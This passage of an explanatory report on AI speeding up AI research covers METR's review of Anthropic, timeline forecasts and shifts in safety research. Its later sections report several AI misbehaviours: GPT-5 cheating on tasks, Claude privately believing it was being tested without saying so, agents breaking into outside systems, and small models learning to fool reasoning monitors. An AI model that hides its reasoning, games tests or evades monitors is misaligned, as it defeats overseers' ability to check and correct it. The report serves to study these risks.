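- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The 1.7 figure doesn't contradict her, because the threshold is a doubling of overall progress, and AI need only be a plausible cause of it. A better reason to doubt her is that METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the baseline in the policy is the fastest sustained rate. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the company had a faster stretch before AI was much help, recent progress could be twice METR's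 baseline and still not meet the threshold.

In May 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with that conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. It had also overlooked the chance that AI could speed research up a great deal before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case rested substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

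By August it was much harder to tell whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, and said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic was more candid in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

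Measurements this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from two, so the decision that the models were below the threshold depended on how Anthropic chose to treat the uncertainty. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its assessment in November. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

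### The reasoning-training explanation

The main alternative to METR's account starts from an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering.

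nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024 and continued after METR's assessment, breaks this trend down by company. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no sign of one at the time. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and neither is moving at four times its original rate. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change isn't simply the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving about a year later.

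Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December allow a partial check. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists pretraining losses and AECI scores for several models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have the same loss to three decimal places, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Nearly all of the 15.5-point gain must have come after pretraining.

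Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added, though it admits that this is partly guesswork. If so, Anthropic had begun reasoning training by February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. That delay counts against nostalgebraist's argument if reasoning training works immediately. But the score rose only seven points from 3.6 to 3.7, less than half of OpenAI's gain, so most of the benefit may have come later, when Anthropic scaled the method up.

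METR's assessment offers a partial reply. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, which could include reasoning training, but its claim is about the present. Cotra reads the assessment as saying that the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, but that AI is the main reason it has stayed high. METR's grounds for this are redacted. The public trend alone can't establish it, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024, without help from capable agents.

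Pretraining loss is another clue. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and 机器之心 reports that the loss of Anthropic's unreleased November model fell sharply. Reasoning training doesn't explain a drop in pretraining loss, so something else must have improved as well. The cause could be better algorithms found with AI's help or just a bigger training run, and the evidence comes from only one model.

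A different objection concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which METR's finding about training runs doesn't cover. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power to test their extra ideas. If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. If research became twice as fast, AI would then account for a speedup of about 1.4 times.

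Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, so his figure depends on whether it really expanded research computing that much. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it worth having, AI arguably still caused the whole gain. Separating AI's contribution from that of computing power matters more for policy, because a government could slow AI research by limiting computing power if the extra computing power accounts for much of the gain.

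Some of the missing data would distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic could publish how much reinforcement learning each model received and its score before and after. If most of the faster progress since October 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist would be largely right about its cause. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether Anthropic was also getting more from the same pretraining compute, a gain that reasoning training can't explain. Monthly figures for research computing would test Tadepalli's argument.

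Even complete records would not show how much of the software improvement Anthropic's researchers would have achieved without AI. To learn that, a lab could withhold each new internal model from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, then compare how much they and the other teams improved training. Like the developers in METR's trial, the teams without the model might save their best ideas until they got it, but a company has more control over what its teams work on than METR had over the developers.

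## Can the trend be projected to fully automated research?

If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, it is easy to calculate when agents will reach any given length of task. A horizon of h hours that doubles every D months reaches H hours after

D · log₂(H / h) months

In May 2026 the longest horizon METR could measure reliably was 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take roughly 3.4 doublings. That would take 12 months at November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or 24 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months. The table adds two other starting points, the horizon of about a working week from November's press reports and the horizon of just over two hours that OpenAI's figures imply for its own research tasks.

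| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.6 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | spring 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | mid-2027 | summer 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | early 2028 | early 2030 |
| 2 h 13 min, October 2026 (OpenAI's research tasks) | 5 months | spring 2029 | late 2030 |

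The projected date depends as much on the kind of work as on the doubling time. Agents might complete half of month-long METR-style tasks in 2027 but not half of month-long research tasks at OpenAI until 2029.

All of these dates depend on growth staying exponential well beyond the longest tasks anyone has tested. They also leave out the hardest part of the forecast, which is how long a horizon agents would need to replace a lab's researchers. Nobody knows how long that is, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon would let a company replace even its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

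### Forecasts that moved

Even one-year forecasts have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but not by a very large jump.

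Cotra, by contrast, underestimated the growth. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent, faster growth continued. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

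If the best horizon was 40 hours in late November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December. Her January forecast would then be too low by a factor of about two, and her March guess too high by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, but even a forecaster who knows the data well can evidently miss by that much in either direction within a year.

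The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

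By April the forecasts were getting shorter again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of METR's new task set and newly tested models. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The second change removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time, but no measurement had shown that one year was the right requirement.

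The group had become uneasy about relying on time horizons, so in August it turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest forecast using this measure assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The group interpreted Anthropic's staff surveys as implying a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to late 2027.

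After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

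| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

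The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They mostly use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it, so if those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

The February date depends most on the acceleration figure of 1.7. To get the date, the group ran its model with many different settings and discarded the runs that didn't match that figure. This treats the figure as known, although METR's range was wide and AI's share was a guess. When the group also required the acceleration to have been just 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

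A probability of 4% means odds of 24 to one against. Even if METR was four times as likely to publish these findings with a true acceleration of at least 1.7 as with a lower one, the odds would still be six to one against. The authors could reasonably reply that they never fully trusted the model that produced the 4%, and that a surprise this large is a reason to trust it less. But in that case, the model is also a poor way to predict what happens next.

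### Better models, more labour, better models

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often draw together from METR's assessment. One is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the second depends on whether this loop gets stronger over time even without extra computing power:

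1. Better models do more of the work of researchers.
2. The extra labour makes research as a whole more effective.
3. More effective research produces better models.

METR's assessment changed his mind most about how much labour better models supply. Quality-adjusted research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown very fast while capability scores rose by about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected such growth to require a much larger rise in the scores.

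Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour makes research more effective, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. On 12 November he wrote that the twofold speed-up ruled out strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. Six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because Anthropic may also have increased its computing power for experiments.

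Some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably came from AI becoming easier to improve, so the same research effort achieved more than he had expected. If AI didn't supply much extra labour, research must have become more productive, unless hiring or computing power for experiments grew unusually fast. More productive research also strengthens the loop, which is a problem for people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up.

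As an invented example of how the steps combine, suppose one round of improvement gives a lab ten times as much research labour. With fixed computing power and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, research becomes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as effective. If new ideas have meanwhile become 2.5 times as hard to find, the next round goes 1.4 times as fast. If the models supply only three times as much labour, research becomes 1.8 times as effective, and the next round goes 0.73 times as fast. With these numbers, progress accelerates only if each round multiplies labour by more than about 5.3.

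An early date for automated research doesn't imply an explosion in AI progress. Agents could take over all AI research in 2027, and progress might then settle at three times its old pace because experiments use all the available computing power. Agents could also take until 2040 and then set off an explosion. Recent fast progress brings full automation closer whatever caused it, but it is evidence for an explosion only if its cause is self-reinforcing. If Anthropic progressed faster mainly by buying more computing power for experiments, forecasts of full automation should still move earlier, but this would be little evidence that AI research can keep speeding itself up without more computing power.

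Davidson says he has changed his mind strongly about timelines and moderately about an explosion. He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating, but he thinks automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the pace then stayed constant.

Superintelligence would be a further step after automated AI research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines often expect progress to stall between the two, for example because AI companies can't easily collect data on other kinds of work. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give those people no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects a quick transition and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

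### Why progress might slow down

Computing power for experiments is the limit that forecasters discuss most. In Greenblatt's formula, a lab with fixed computing power needs about 66 times as much research labour to make software progress ten times as fast. Agents might supply that much labour, but they also need computing power to run. Davidson thinks it plausible that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, and faster research on small models would miss those.

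METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is the best evidence against an early cap on the trend. But the finding covers only the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and METR was not confident in it.

A lab that speeds up also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it has to keep adding research labour to maintain its faster pace. Cotra notes that the number of human researchers is growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. She expects better models to provide the increase, and warns that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple series shows how that can happen. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If every such step doubles the pace again, the next step takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the infinite series adds up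 to a year. If each step raises the pace by only 20%, the series adds up to three years.

Tadepalli doubts that the uplift is large enough for this. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes researchers seven times as fast, a lab should be willing to lose 91% of its computing power for experiments rather than give up AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an acceleration of roughly 1.1.

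The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 and so left out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not nearly as high as seven. He also sees Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as a sign that better internal models aren't decisive, since many observers had thought its models were weaker than its rivals'. He concedes that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains.

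Reasoning training may also stop growing so fast. Labs could scale it up quickly because it began as a small part of their budgets. If it takes 1% of a lab's training compute and grows tenfold a year, it takes up the whole budget in two years and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. Some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time of horizons to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't done so by November 2026, but reasoning training may not have taken up the whole budget yet. If the doubling time does return to seven months, the first table's date for a horizon of one working year moves from 2028 to 2030.

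Larger models raise the same problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, considered in spring 2026 whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration. He thought a one-off jump in training compute was a more likely explanation. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Such a jump brings future progress forward, but a company can't keep making them. Anthropic's later internal models stayed on the faster trend, which weakens his explanation. Even a temporary boost could start an acceleration if it makes agents good enough to speed up research themselves.

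Some research work may be hard to automate. If AI does 90% of a project a hundred times as fast and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the whole project goes only about nine times as fast, because the human part now takes up more than 90% of the total time.

Many forecasters nevertheless expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an agent that can plan and correct its errors for several weeks should be able to do so for several months. A commenter on Todd's article objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can complete features over several weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project with a million lines of code. Agents don't have to develop as people do, but a two-year project may require different skills from one that takes several weeks.

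Results on real work give a reason to doubt the projection. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal tasks. Critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

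### Whether forecasters followed the evidence or each other

Forecasters had good reasons to shorten their timelines in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

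Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months mostly happened within six to 18. But all of these forecasts cover the same short period, and many were wrong for the same reason: nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. The errors are therefore closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of separate ones. Forecasters were also more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

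Forecasters also show clear signs of influencing each other. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for uplift in August, rather than the 3.5 months suggested by the survey data, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her November article. The AI Futures Project used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a participant admits that his median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with some colleagues and only years away after he talks with Kokotajlo.

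Deferring to well-informed colleagues is often sensible, and it made Kokotajlo's forecast more cautious, but it means outsiders shouldn't count each forecast as separate evidence. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all revised their views within a week of the same heavily redacted document. Their agreement is better evidence of how they read METR's assessment than of whether the assessment is right.

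Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of these people were belatedly accepting what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months, and worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if none had arrived by the end of 2028. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's revisions are so asymmetric.

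In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them to earlier ones, which counts against pure herding. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more conservative from the start, says the scenario's authors drifted towards its position during 2025 before two of them "snapped back". OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, which came out eight days after the group's November update, suggest slower progress than the update assumes. The group's next revision will show whether it gives this unwelcome data as much weight as it gave METR's.

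## How these views have shaped research priorities

A researcher who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 has little reason to start a project that will finish in 2032, but one who expects this in 2040 has time to wait for the results. Since mid-2025 several research groups have changed their plans, and some cite more capable agents as a reason.

A stated reason for a change of plan is good evidence when the change has a date and was accompanied by a shift in money or staff. Timing alone is weak evidence because agents' tasks grew longer throughout this period, so anything new in AI research coincided with that growth.

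### Two interpretability teams change course

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it now instead favours research that can help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

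Some of Lindsey's reasons come from models' growing abilities. Developers mostly monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, which works less well if it does more of its thinking without words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The break-ins of 2026 also created a need for investigators who can find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

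Another reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible.

The 18-month limit shows that the team cares about speed, but the needs Lindsey describes already exist. Someone who expected AI progress to slow next year could agree with all of them. Believing that time is short doesn't by itself favour the new plan, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier used that belief to promote interpretability, hoping researchers could understand AI systems before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. Short timelines are a reason to change plans only if the old aim looks too hard to reach in time.

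Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether the arrival of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) goes well. The team would choose problems that suit its skills and measure progress empirically. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested. In that work, simple steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, had worked better than more complex methods.

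The longest measured time horizon at that point was about five hours, so the week-long tasks of late 2026 can't have caused DeepMind's change. Wanting to know whether a method works is also a good reason for such a change on any timeline.

Anthropic's newer tools show what the teams get in exchange. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation, a list of numbers that records part of the model's internal state, and describes it in text. The other copy reads only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers:

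activation h → text description → reconstruction ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close as possible to h, so the description has to carry information about the original state. It doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so researchers have to check for both by other methods.

Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team was already doing the new kind of work about ten months before Lindsey's announcement, which is better evidence of a real change than the announcement alone. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

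### METR's changing programme

METR has changed its work more than either interpretability team. In summer 2025, its main risk assessment tested a single model, GPT-5, before release. METR has since added other work, which it describes in its progress reports.

| Progress report | New work | METR's reason |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | Monitoring agents' written reasoning | Reviewing GPT-5's reasoning had exposed many cases of cheating |
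| September to November 2025 | Much longer test tasks | Leading models could already complete many of the existing ones |
| September to November 2025 | Regular risk assessments of whole companies | The GPT-5 evaluation had inspired METR to cover the entire industry |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Early work on testing whether agents would choose to cause harm | Knowing what agents are able to do doesn't show what they would do in practice |
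| March to June 2026 | First published assessment covering several companies | This looks "much more promising" than assessing one model at its release |

Writing longer test tasks is the most direct research response to agents that work on their own for long periods, but it is weak evidence of what researchers fear. Once agents pass nearly every existing task, METR has to write harder ones whether or not its staff find the results alarming.

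In spring 2026, METR simulated working with agents that can complete 200-hour tasks, at a time when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours. This is better evidence that expectations guide the work, because only people who expected horizons to keep growing had a reason to try it. In July, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which examines whether AI's help with AI research could lead to self-sustaining acceleration. METR had already called tracking that help a top priority in summer 2025.

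The monitoring research also depends on how capable agents become. In an experiment METR reported in autumn 2025, a model had to solve a PhD-level science problem while convincing an automated monitor that it was working in a different field. When the problem required reasoning, monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective, largely because the model nearly always wrote out its plan for evading them. In software tasks, models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors. METR wants to find out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can be than the agent it watches.

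These results explain why Lindsey's concern matters to METR too. A monitor that catches agents by reading their plans will catch fewer if they stop writing those plans down. A monitor can also fail more directly. In METR's early tests, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) learned to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o after training against it.

METR's move to assessing whole companies makes sense if the danger comes from agents working inside them. A test at release comes too late to assess months of internal use, and a test of one model can't show whether the company would notice several agents misbehaving. METR still tests single models, and it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

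Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August risk report under METR's old terms with Anthropic, which have since changed. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment a month earlier and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

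The timing makes the security incidents a strong rival explanation for that decision. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the wave of incidents. She attributes the growing support for a slower pace to the incidents combined with an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Learning that its agents had broken into other people's systems would give a company enough reason to want more oversight, even without a forecast for 2027. But the two causes are hard to separate, because agents' ability to work unwatched for long periods made some of those incidents possible.

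The sceptical view has also influenced METR's research. After seeing people reject agents' code that had passed automatic tests, METR began studying how benchmark success relates to real usefulness. According to METR, that research was still under way the following winter. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement, which also address the gap between benchmark success and usefulness.

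### Money, workshops and governments

METR's appeal to donors provides the clearest example of a dollar figure for these priorities. In late 2025, METR said that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of three areas, risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring, or roughly $15 million in total. The appeal is evidence of METR's plans, but not of donors' beliefs. By June 2026, however, METR was crediting "generous support from donors" with helping it hire researchers and operations staff. This record makes METR the best-documented case, but it is unrepresentative because testing autonomous agents was already its purpose.

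Self-improving AI has become more visible at conferences. Field and colleagues mention a 2026 workshop called "AI with Recursive Self Improvement" at a major machine-learning conference. They recruited some of their interviewees from an earlier workshop on foundation models that improve themselves without human supervision, so the subject had an academic audience before agents could complete day-long tasks. A workshop's existence also doesn't show whether its organisers want to build such systems, control them or only study them. For both reasons, the timing of the 2026 workshop is only weak evidence that views about long-task agents have shaped research priorities.

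Government institutes have taken up some of the same work. The UK AI Security Institute used a METR dataset of agents cheating and otherwise undermining tests to check how reliably different monitors detect such behaviour. At least one government unit uses METR's software for running evaluations on a very large scale. According to its home page, METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Governments might want tools for testing agents even if they expected no intelligence explosion.

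The largest change is the effort companies put into training agents for longer coding tasks, and commercial demand explains it better than researchers' views do. Customers pay for agents that finish more work without help, so a lab with no opinion about recursive self-improvement would still train them. Commercial demand also better explains the harder coding benchmarks from companies that sell coding agents, and much of the research on reviewing AI-written code. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher has both commercial and scientific motives, and its public statements can't show which matters more.

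Safety concerns and commercial demand could both explain the work on production monitors, because Anthropic's customers also want agents that stay within their limits. Commercial demand explains METR's company assessments less well, because METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research at the company.

### Slow research and short timelines

Planning for an early deadline could leave too few resources for the slow, basic work that safety may eventually depend on. One example comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire. In October 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, he argued that neural networks may be far easier to understand than most researchers, including himself, had believed.

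Researchers had thought that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata concluded that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found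 about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

If Cammarata is right, two leading teams moved away from full explanation just as it became more realistic. Other researchers doubt his claim. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's estimate doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much easier than knowing how billions of connections produce a decision.

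Cammarata's essay also partly supports the teams that changed course. He criticises the common practice of training a second model to untangle the first, which was a central method of the old programme. Dropping that method was reasonable even if another method could lead to full understanding.

Cotra's argument also points to neglected work on measurement. She worries that people are discussing audits and ways to verify safety commitments before anyone has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught models to do well on them. An auditor can't do much without a reliable test, so even people with short timelines need basic research on measurement.

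A slow research project can be the better choice even if AI will probably take over AI research before it is finished. Suppose that a five-year project would do three times as much good as a quick one if it finished before the takeover, and none if it finished later. The slow project is better as long as its chance of finishing in time is above one in three. It is therefore still better with a 60% chance of finishing too late, but not with a 70% chance. The factor of three is invented, and nobody can estimate it well for basic research. The calculation also ignores what other researchers are doing. If most of them have already switched to quick projects, one more adds less.

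Defenders of the quick projects can reply that the harm has already begun, and that a complete theory of neural networks in 2032 would not help anyone investigate a break-in this year. They can also deny that basic work is being neglected. Lindsey's team still studies how models think and how their training generalises to new situations. *Reverse engineering*, a page from a review of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking networks apart to understand them. The page lists the DeepMind team's post among its critiques, so the estimate reflects at least the start of that team's pivot, but probably not Anthropic's.

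PIRAMID, a group that does fundamental research for AI safety, including learning theory, plans to expand. After spending much of the past year building behind the scenes, it set targets for the next six to 12 months in *PIRAMID progress and plans*. That schedule is shorter than Anthropic's 18 months even though PIRAMID does basic science, perhaps because it has to show potential collaborators and supporters that its approach works.

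Agents may eventually make this choice less stark by speeding up slow research. Cammarata wants large numbers of agents to run experiments that test explanations of neurons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their translation tool did better than other agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But in both cases, a person chose the question. If researchers postpone basic work until agents can do it, they will need agents with better judgement than today's and enough human experts still in the field to notice when the agents are wrong.

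## How these views have shaped careers and new organisations

Some people have changed employers because of what they think AI agents will soon be able to do. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who resigned publicly or founded an organisation, and so had a reason to explain themselves. Researchers who stay at a lab, or decide never to apply to one, rarely publish their reasons, so the public cases illustrate some people's motives but can't be used to estimate how common those motives are.

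### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026, writing on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of a TIME interview, he says he left because he had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was "not under control", not because of any single breakthrough.

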